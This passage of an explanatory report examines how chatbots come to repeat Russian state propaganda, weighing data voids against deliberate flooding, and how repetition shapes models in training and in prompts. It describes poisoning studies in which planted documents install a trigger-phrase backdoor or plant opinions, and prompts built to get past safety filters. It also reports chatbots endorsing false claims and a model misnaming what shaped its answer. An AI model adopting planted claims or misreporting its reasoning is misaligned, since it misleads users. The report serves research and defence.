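The academic study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputed that result, objecting that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers, had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had confused repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation. NewsGuard states in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it gives researchers newer false claims and prompts on request. It also reported debunked answers separately, so the last objection must concern how it classified particular answers, which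 outsiders cannot settle without the classification rules.

The researchers ran their own test in April 2025, entering 13 English prompts into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites. They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

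These 416 answers are weaker evidence than 416 independent answers would be. Each prompt accounts for 32 of them, and three of the four chatbots changed their verdict only 3% to 4% of the time when the researchers repeated a prompt. The effective number of observations is therefore probably much closer to 52, one for each combination of prompt and chatbot, than to 416. With only 13 prompts, the choice of prompts could explain much of the gap between 5% and NewsGuard's 33.5%.

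Another campaign is a clearer case of one source appearing to be many. *GEO for Geopolitics*, a study by Miller, Perry and Devine that the British think tank Demos published in July 2026, examines the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The organisation presents itself as a human rights group, but its founder was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles, questioned models from five companies about them in English, French and German, and collected 3,000 answers.

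Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the claims or repeated them uncritically as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without disclosing that the source was sanctioned, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. When asked whether human meat was being sent to Ukrainian warehouses and shops, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence. OpenAI replied that the study had used a retired model available only to developers, not the public version of ChatGPT.

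Miller (2026) reports in *AI Manipulation* that the answers cited the foundation's material through 437 different links. All of the links led to material from one organisation, so someone who counted them could mistake them for broad agreement.

Miller and colleagues also argue that the operation had prepared its pages for AI systems to find. Part of their evidence is that 98% of the pages they checked set no limit on how much text AI crawlers, the programs that collect web text for AI systems, could take. Many ordinary websites allow this too, so the figure is weak evidence without a comparison. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, accepts that chatbots go along with about one in six leading questions about invented stories, but rejects the conclusion that Russia deliberately rigged the sites for AI.

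### Data voids

The researchers who ran the April 2025 test attributed the Pravda citations to data voids instead. A data void is a topic that few trustworthy sources have written about, so a search returns whatever exists. All 34 citations of Pravda sites were in answers to NewsGuard's prompts or to the five prompts about obscure Pravda stories, and none were in answers to prompts about widely debunked claims.

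Invented events create data voids. In 2026, Kremlin-aligned sites reported that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives this as an example of a false claim. News organisations do not normally report that a village has not changed hands. Someone who searches for the capture may therefore find several reports that it happened and none that it didn't, even if the claim is false.

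If other sources would probably have reported a real capture, their silence can be evidence against it. Suppose a capture is as likely as not, and that Russian state media would announce it with probability 90% if it were real and 50% if it weren't. The announcement alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and raises the probability of a capture from 50% to 64%. Suppose also that independent monitors would confirm a real capture 80% of the time and wrongly confirm a false one 2% of the time. Their silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.98, or about 0.2. If the monitors work independently of state media, the two pieces of evidence together lower the probability to 27%.

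The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit research group, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such topics in 2026. It asked about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media hardly covered. For each model, 128 answers concerned contested or false claims.

| What the model did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
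| Repeated it with a warning or rebuttal | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without a judgement | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

Both models usually repeated the claim, but they treated it differently. When asked about Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation, only Russian state media reports citing the ministry. In effect, it considered where the reports originated rather than how many there were. Over eight attempts at the same question, Mistral's answers ranged from confirming that Russia had taken the village, with the ministry named as the source, to finding no evidence of a capture.

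These percentages describe performance on topics chosen because good sources were scarce, so they are weak evidence about performance on ordinary questions. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the false premise. An attack on such a famous building attracts independent reporters, so a data void is unlikely.

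Even a prominent topic can have a temporary data void when nobody has yet checked a new false story. On October 20, 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. This could have happened because there was little early reporting, or because the tools failed to find or use corrections that were already available.

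Some mistakes that look like the effect of a campaign may be the model's own inventions. Hovhannisyan and colleagues collected 504 answers from four chatbots about seven disinformation narratives in Armenia. When the questions were neutral, 12 answers (7.2%) contained direct propaganda. Eleven of these concerned the false story that foreign celebrities were criticising the prime minister, which fake videos had spread in March 2026. The chatbots may have picked up the story from the web, or they may have guessed that some celebrity must have criticised him, since the question was broad. Gemini named two people for whom the researchers could find no such criticism.

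### Citing a source and endorsing its claim

These audits measure different things. A chatbot can cite a propaganda site to debunk it, or repeat the site's claim as fact without citing anything. In the April 2025 test, only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. About a third of the remaining 30 presented the Pravda sites as one side of a set of conflicting reports, which may lend the sites credibility even though it doesn't endorse them.

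Counting citations can also mislead readers about which chatbot supports false claims most often. Almost all the Pravda citations in that test came from Copilot, but Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. The Global Disinformation Index similarly found that Claude read more Russian state-aligned and sanctioned sites than Mistral did, but presented their claims as true less often. Some of Claude's searches also produced no citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to identify its sources.

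Failure rates also depend on what counts as failure. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, tested chatbots on false claims favourable to China. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused to answer, which leaves the user uninformed but does not endorse the claim.

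Another investigation, by Reporters Without Borders, found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok would summarise and quote articles from Russian outlets under EU sanctions when asked, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). This may undermine the sanctions, but supplying an article on request does not involve judging its claims to be true.

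### Flooding or data voids?

The April 2025 researchers reasoned that successful grooming should produce Pravda citations across many kinds of prompts. They found such citations only for narrow prompts and concluded that data voids were the better explanation. But a flood of copies would also work best on narrow topics, where it has little competition, so the pattern they found is likely under either explanation.

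The explanations are also compatible. A campaign can create a data void by inventing an event, then fill it. Lawfare describes how a story can spread through fringe outlets until AI systems that search for its distinctive terms find the same falsehood everywhere. The search returns many reports because of the flood, and no contradiction because of the void.

How much it helps to remove copies of a false claim depends on how much their number matters. If a single page is enough to mislead a model in a data void, removing a thousand copies would achieve little as long as one remains. The Global Disinformation Index tried blocking 191 known sites from Claude's search results. Those sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers without the block, and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar in the two conditions, at 10 and 13. This may be because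 sites missing from the list carried the same claims, though the test was too small to rule out a real difference.

The largest of these audits suggests that neither explanation accounts for most citations of Russian state sources. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews. The share of answers that cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states depended heavily on the language.

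| Language of the answers | Share citing a hostile-state source |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations. Most were of openly Russian state media and institutions. The share of answers with such citations did not rise before the election, though it might have if a campaign had been timed to influence the vote. The sources also appeared most often on well-documented topics, whereas data voids would make them most common on poorly documented ones. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way AI assistants select sources in each language. In a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources.

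An earlier audit seems to conflict with this result. In 2025, ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine, and almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. According to Riddle, the language of the prompt made little difference, while the topic mattered a great deal. However, ISD tested only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and the large difference in the Latvian audit was between Russian and the other languages.

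The answers in the Latvian audit were generally factual, although they rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. An assistant can therefore cite state media without spreading false claims, but it can still count the same evidence twice. For example, Sputnik and TASS both cited the same ministry when they reported the supposed capture of Volnoye. An assistant that retrieves both articles has two reports with one origin, even if nobody wrote either article with language models in mind.

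## What repetition and consistency do to a model in training

An assistant that retrieves both articles about Volnoye can at least compare them, whereas in training each article would adjust the model's weights separately.

### Why prediction rewards frequency

For each word in the training text, the model incurs a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to that word. Suppose that 70% of the sentences about a bridge date its opening to 1932 and 30% date it to 1931, and that nothing else in the sentences shows which date will follow. If the model gives 1932 a probability of q and 1931 the rest, its average penalty is

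−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

If 70% of the training examples give the date as 1932 and 30% give another date, a model that assigns probability q to 1932 has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61, and is 1.07 at q = 0.97. A model that was 97% confident in 1932 would therefore do worse in training than one that matched the frequency of the two dates, even if the evidence justified that confidence.

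A model that matches the frequencies in its training data gives the same answer regardless of how the reports arose. Suppose seven pages give the year as 1932 and three give it as 1931. These are the only possible years, both were equally likely beforehand, and each original page is right 70% of the time.

| Origin of the ten pages | Probability that 1932 is right | Probability from frequency matching |
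|---|---|---|
| All ten are independent | 97% | 70% |
| Seven copies of one page, three copies of another | 50% | 70% |
| Seven copies of one page, three independent pages | 16% | 70% |

Frequency matching therefore gives too little weight to independent agreement and too much to copies. If the model always outputs its most probable answer, that answer will be 1932 in all three cases.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can give a high probability to a false statement even if its next-word probabilities perfectly match the observed frequencies.

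In simple cases, real models come close to matching the frequencies in their training data. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four small models on pairs of conflicting answers. The models then gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities, such as 43% and 41% in GPT-2 XL and 37% each in a Qwen3 model. Without a conflict, they gave the single answer a probability of 60% to 66%. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) similarly found that in ordinary pretraining, the more often a fact appeared in the OLMo model's training text, the more likely the model was to recall it correctly.

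False answers also have causes other than frequency. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the training objective would produce some errors even if every training document were correct.

### Why scattered errors might lose

Suppose that half of the solutions to a type of arithmetic problem are correct, and that the other half each contain one of twelve equally common errors. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error about 4%. The correct answer is the most probable one, just as a culprit can get the most votes even when most witnesses pick someone else. But the errors together also have a probability of 50%.

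The correct answer might also get more than its half. Every correct solution trains the model in the same procedure, which then works on new problems, whereas the model has to memorise random errors one at a time. It might therefore learn the procedure better than the errors. But if the errors all follow one false rule, they also reinforce each other, and the correct answer should lose this advantage.

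In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some training sets, while in others every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

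Krestnikov then listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for each problem, 12 on average for random errors, and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)]

A model that reproduces the training frequencies has a share of exactly 50%, no matter how many errors are possible. The table compares this share with the usual pairwise score, the percentage of problems where the model assigns a higher probability per character to the correct solution than to one wrong solution.

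| Model size (parameters) | Share, random errors | Pairwise score, random errors | Share, one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer had a modest advantage over random errors and none over the consistent false rule. On a second set of problems, the figures at this size were 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against the false rule.

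Small models give some probability to solutions they have never seen, so their low shares do not show a preference for falsehood. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no wrong solutions, the correct answer's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The shares for the consistent rule were just below 50% because its wrong solutions were slightly shorter than the correct ones, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the share at 86 million parameters was 49.3%.

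### Why the pairwise score exaggerates

The pairwise score compares the correct solution with only one of the possible errors. In the example with twelve errors, a model that matches frequencies assigns a probability of 50% to the correct answer and 4% to each error. It therefore gets a perfect score, even though it assigns the errors together the same probability as the correct answer.

Krestnikov showed this by varying the number of false rules and choosing one at random for each problem. With two rules instead of one, the smallest model's pairwise score rose from 47% to 79%, while the correct answer's share stayed at 48%. With ten rules, the pairwise score was 90% and the share had fallen to 39%.

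An earlier version of the paper treated the jump as evidence that models favour truth because it is easier to compress. On this theory, training favours the set of answers with the shortest description, so the longer a false rule takes to describe, the less probability the model should give it relative to the truth. Random errors have the longest description because each must be stored separately.

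Another experiment tested the compression theory more directly. The false rule added a number to the first product in each problem, taking it from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. A longer table takes more information to store, so the models should have favored the correct answer more as the table grew. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share rose from 56% to 72% when compared with the one wrong solution in the training text, but fell from 56% to 51% when compared with all the wrong solutions that the table allowed. The models had not fully learned the longer tables, so they spread their probability over several errors, and a comparison with only one error made this uncertainty look like a preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore withdrew compression as a measured cause and kept it only as a possible interpretation.

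The shortest table also produced an exception to the main result, so consistency does not always protect a false rule. With only one number in the table, the false rule is perfectly consistent, yet the correct answer had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. The false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has not tested an explanation for why it lost.

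### Errors that a model can predict

The deciding factor seems to be whether the model can predict the error from the problem. Krestnikov trained larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, on three kinds of error. Random errors were unpredictable, and consistent errors repeated the same mistake every time. Errors of the third kind, which Krestnikov calls learnable, again came from a table of ten numbers, but the last digit of one number in the problem determined which entry to use, so a model could learn the pattern. The results table gives the correct answer's share on new problems, among solutions of equal length.

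| Errors in training | 418 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One consistent rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Learnable | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

The learnable errors pushed the correct answer's share below 50% at every size. The share was close to 50% when the choice of error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn.

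The models may not have adopted the false pattern. The correct answer still had 64% to 72% of the probability when compared only with the error that the pattern selected. The shortfall came from other possible errors, so the models' arithmetic predictions may simply have been less certain. Krestnikov could not separate the two explanations because the study had kept only ratios of probabilities and had deleted the models' weights.

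Frequency could easily outweigh any advantage of the truth. When 60% of the training solutions followed a consistent false rule, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, the model favoured the false solution in 90% of pairs. These pairwise scores are not inflated, because a consistent rule allows only one wrong solution per problem. Random errors had less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer made up 20% of the training solutions but had a share of 36%.

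In these experiments, a consistent false rule is like a coordinated campaign in which all the false reports agree, while random errors are like independent witnesses who make different mistakes. Under Bayes' rule, agreement among a few independent witnesses can make a claim nearly certain, but training gave the correct answer an advantage of only a few percentage points.

### What small models can show about large ones

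These results show that predicting text does not by itself favour truth over consistent error. They are much weaker evidence about how often the most capable current models will repeat a false claim, and Krestnikov makes no claims about such models. The advantage of truth over random errors did not grow between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to show what happens in much larger models.

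Arithmetic also makes the truth easier to learn, because one procedure gives every correct answer. No procedure gives the opening dates of bridges, so a model has to memorise the true date just as it would a false one. It may still learn the true date when errors are scattered, because no single error is common, but no general rule gives the true date an extra advantage.

Krestnikov tried to extend the test to Wikipedia by replacing names in its paragraphs. In one version, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models with up to 86 million parameters favoured the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not filter out this consistent falsehood either. Random replacements allowed far too many possible false paragraphs to calculate this share.

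A frontier model can also do things that the experiment did not allow. It can work through a calculation before answering, search for a source, or draw on later training that rewarded correct answers. These abilities help most with claims that can be checked. When a model without a search tool gives an obscure date, it relies almost entirely on the text it learned from.

### Repeating false claims to a trained model

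Developers often update a model by continuing its training on new text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) studied what happens when that text repeats falsehoods about things the model already knows. They tested four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 52 facts, such as the cheetah being the fastest land animal. The new text stated each fact or a plausible false alternative in many styles, including news reports and forum posts.

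| Share of false statements in the new text | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

Typically 25% to 35% of answers matched neither the fact nor the falsehood. Of the remaining answers, roughly four in ten were false when half of the statements were false, which is fairly close to frequency matching. Answers stayed the same over long stretches of training and then switched quickly. When all the statements were false, the answers shifted visibly after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

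This was a harsh test because the new text contained only statements about these facts. A real update, or the news stream of a model that kept learning after release, would mix such statements with a lot of other material. The false answers carried over only partly when the researchers asked the same questions in Russian. The models gave fewer correct answers than before, but more of their wrong answers were unclear.

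A model can learn to repeat a false sentence without using it consistently. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models of up to 48 billion parameters on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 1,000 such statements per country, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 96% to 100% of direct tests.

Tian and Rizoiu then had the models answer questions in a game. A player following a fixed rule had to find a country's capital among eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The player picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after false training than after the same amount of truthful training. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, favoured the false capital in 99.4% of direct tests, but the player picked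 it in only 2.8% of games.

Training on false claims still caused errors that the direct tests missed. The player found the true capital less often with all eight models. With Gemma-2-9B, its success rate fell from 88% to 62%, mostly because it picked cities that were neither the true nor the false capital. A direct question can therefore overstate how far a false claim has spread through a model's other answers and miss errors the claim has caused.

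In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over fires they were suspected of lighting deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5 models on the misleading posts, on corrected versions or on unrelated text, then asked them for summaries and briefings about the fires. The models trained on the misleading posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after the unrelated text. Many of these answers repeated the story without the false number. In a follow-up test, models also reported arson arrests after training on posts that described such arrests but gave the correct number, 24.

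### How many documents does it take?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that planted documents can change a model's behaviour even when they are a tiny fraction of its training text. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. About 250 planted documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

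The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In a second set of experiments, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on ordinary text gradually weakened the effect. Neither behaviour involves believing a false claim. A trigger phrase that occurs nowhere else is like a data void, because no other documents show the model a different continuation. A false date for a famous bridge would be contradicted by every page that gives the true one, so the number of true reports should matter much more in that case.

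False claims seem to need more documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on artificial documents that all assumed a false fact, and the models typically began to treat it as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. With the amount of training held fixed, repeating a smaller set of documents more often worked just as well for plausible false facts. Highly implausible ones needed a greater variety of documents.

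Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted opinions, such as that one car maker is better than another, in the training text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The opinions had no trigger phrase. Without them, the largest model favoured the chosen company in about 52% of tests. This rose to 64% when the planted opinions made up 0.001% of the training text, and to 72% when they made up 0.1%.

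After further training to follow instructions, most of the effect disappeared in the larger models, and only two or three percentage points remained in the largest. This later training contained no planted opinions, but it did not specifically correct the earlier ones. The result is encouraging, though the models had no strong view on these opinions at the start.

### Removing duplicates from training text

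Developers routinely remove duplicate text before training, mainly because duplicates waste computing and make models memorise passages. This also means the model trains on fewer copies of the same report.

The developers of K2-V2, an open model, removed about 17% of their documents as exact duplicates and then looked for near-copies. According to *K2-V2* (2025), an important benefit was that the developers could then choose which documents to repeat. How often a model sees a claim therefore depends on developers' choices as well as on how often the claim appears on the web.

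Text matching cannot catch reworded claims. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a filter that also compares meanings. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the developers remove documents whose lists are too similar. This filter and the removal of exact duplicates together cut the text by 11.6%.

Reworded copies act more like exact copies as models improve. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 texts or altered their spelling, and measured how each version would adjust a model's weights. In weak models, the adjustments depended largely on superficial features such as the language. As models got stronger, a text and its translation adjusted the weights in more similar ways.

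Kazdan and colleagues derive an effective number of documents. For different documents with the same meaning, their formula reduces to the one for the effective number of sources, except that ρ is now the fraction of each adjustment that comes from the shared meaning. A careful reader would use such a number to discount repeated reports, but ordinary training adds up the adjustments without any discount. With ten rewordings, the shared part is added ten times, while the differences partly cancel out.

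A filter that removes documents with similar meanings could correct this, but it could also remove good evidence. If two historians independently find the same date and describe it in similar words, the filter may keep only one of their pages. Like the reader in Bara's proof, the filter cannot tell copies from independent agreement using the reports alone.

Filters can also miss a repeated claim if the documents around it differ. Removing duplicate documents did not stop the planted opinions that Graf and colleagues studied, and neither did having a language model rewrite the text, which developers sometimes do to produce more training material. About two-thirds of the planted claims survived. Some developers also remove repeated passages within documents, but *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that they must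 then decide how many copies of each passage to keep. A number chosen for training efficiency may not be right for weighing evidence.

### Can models learn which sources to trust?

Frequency would be less of a problem if models learned more from reliable sources. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) showed that this can happen without any special training method.

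They gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

1. The model saw statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each marked with one of two meaningless tags. It also saw questions and answers about xyz. Statements with the first tag always fitted the answers, and statements with the second tag never did.
2. The model saw statements about new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions or answers that could show whether they were true.

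The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases. The model's answers matched the statements with the first tag more often, so it had learned more from the source that had proved reliable. The effect was small. It first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size.

When the tags were right 95% of the time in the first stage, the model relied on them too heavily, learning more from false statements with the reliable tag than from true statements with the unreliable one. When asked directly who an alias referred to, the model did better on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag, a result that remains unexplained.

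The model also had no direct access to the truth, so a source counted as reliable if its statements fitted the rest of the training text. A source that repeated a widespread myth would also count as reliable, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings could mislead models in this way.

*Formality is Favored* (2024) suggests that the same process may shape how models respond to writing style. When training texts conflicted, models tended to learn the version written like a newspaper or scientific report. The researchers think this is because such texts agree with other training data more often, and they tested this explanation with invented sources that agreed with other texts to different degrees. If they are right, models are more likely to learn a false claim written like a news report than the same claim in an informal post.

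Later experiments added real source labels to training text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw each document's web address needed 60 billion tokens, or pieces of words, to match the test results of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic did not help. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores do speed up training, but coarse ones make no noticeable difference.

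Faster learning does not show that the model treats some sources as more reliable than others. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) offers two explanations for the benefit of labels. The model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or the labels may help it organise the text regardless of quality. In that study, topic labels written by a model worked about as well as web domains, which fits the second explanation better.

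Some evidence suggests that models associate sources with credibility. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models trained on images and text treat some news outlets as more credible than others, roughly in line with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. But the study covered only eight outlets, and the ratings are disputed.

Labels can also help developers trace a model's behaviour. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to name the dataset from which it learned a response. But a dataset can contain millions of pages, so its name doesn't show where a particular claim originated. A web address is more precise, but it identifies the page's publisher, who may have copied the claim. If fifty newspapers print the same agency story, their articles have fifty addresses, and a model that has learned to rely on all fifty could still count the story fifty times.

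## How models weigh agreeing documents in the prompt

If all fifty newspaper articles appear together in a prompt, a model can compare them and might detect that they share sentences or all credit the same agency. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether models use such clues, mostly by adding agreeing documents to a prompt and measuring how much the answer changed.

The results are easiest to judge when the prompt shows where each document came from. A second document that visibly repeats the first adds no evidence (its likelihood ratio is 1), so the model should answer as if it had read only the first.

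### Repeating a weaker source

Retrieved documents often disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous. The model's answer then depends on which documents it follows.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers invented the people, buildings and products in the prompts so that the models could not rely on facts from training. Each prompt contained two tables that described the same person or thing but differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The model had to choose between the two versions, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each.

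The researchers first showed models 7,440 such pairs without sources, then attributed each table to an invented source. They used the resulting change in probability to measure a model's preference between the sources. They also showed every pair in both orders, because many models favour an answer based on its position.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having no source. Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users. Eleven models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The preference for higher-circulation newspapers disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, so the models were not simply favouring larger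 numbers.

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users and presented the users' claim in three ways.

| How the users' claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

In the first two prompts, two users make the same claim, so both prompts contain the same information. Yet the effect was more than five times as large when the table appeared twice. Repeating one user's table had almost as much effect, although it added no new source. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources.

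A model can reasonably give a claim somewhat more weight when a second user agrees, because that user might have independent knowledge. Seeing the same user's table twice should not change the model's preference, but all 13 models preferred the user's version to the government's when the table was repeated.

The researchers added a warning to the prompt, telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. The warning weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, returned to its original ranking of sources.

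The models had to answer without reasoning first, so models that reason might do better. In a separate test without repetition, the researchers also offered the answer "Can't be answered". Most models rarely chose it, even when neither table had a source and nothing in the prompt favoured either version.

### Training a model to discount repetition

Schuster and colleagues also trained one small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, to resist repetition. They kept an unchanged version of the model as a teacher and trained a second version, the student, to imitate it. Each training example came in two forms, one showing each table once and the other repeating one of the tables. The student's penalty was

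0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the model's ordinary preferences between sources. The second penalises the student if its answer to the version with repetition differs from the teacher's answer to the version without it.

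The training examples used newspapers and private individuals, while the tests used government agencies, social media users and tables with no source. The researchers also added an instruction to consider credibility.

| Test | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of repetition, government against no source | 45.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Preference for government without repetition | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
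| Effect of repetition, government against social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Preference for government without repetition | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

In the first comparison, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. The kinds of source in the tests were new to the model, so it had learned something more general than a list of trusted names.

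The remedy may still be too blunt, because the second term rewards the student for ignoring a repeated table, and nothing in the training rewards it for giving weight to independent agreement. Exact repetition is also the easiest kind to remove before it reaches a model. Schuster and colleagues point out that repetition would be harder to remove from realistic documents, and they don't know whether their training would work on those.

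*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared how often models changed their answers after reading distinct documents or paraphrases of a single document. The study collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 paragraphs from the web, then showed models paragraphs that opposed their initial answers. Paraphrases changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer in 75.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for distinct documents. Paraphrases also changed three other models' answers more often, by six to nine percentage points.

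Paraphrases changed more answers in total than distinct documents did, but among the answers that changed, changing Gemini's answer took an average of 2.2 paraphrases, compared with 1.4 distinct documents. The higher total therefore does not mean that a paraphrase is worth more than a new document.

Asking a model what influenced its answer is unlikely to reveal double counting. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document mattered most to its answer, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right document on only 26% of the questions.

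### Copies shown to an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether a claim is true or acceptable. Metales and colleagues tested four judges on claims about invented people, such as "Ta Tasken was born in Lima". The prompt listed one-sentence reports, each labelled with an invented news outlet, and asked for a one-word answer, True or False.

All the judges were small or older models. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and phi4 (14 billion) both ran in compressed versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are larger but no longer current, and Pro was allowed only minimal reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best models available now.

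The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each judge accepted. Without any report, the judges accepted at most 1%.

| What the judge saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
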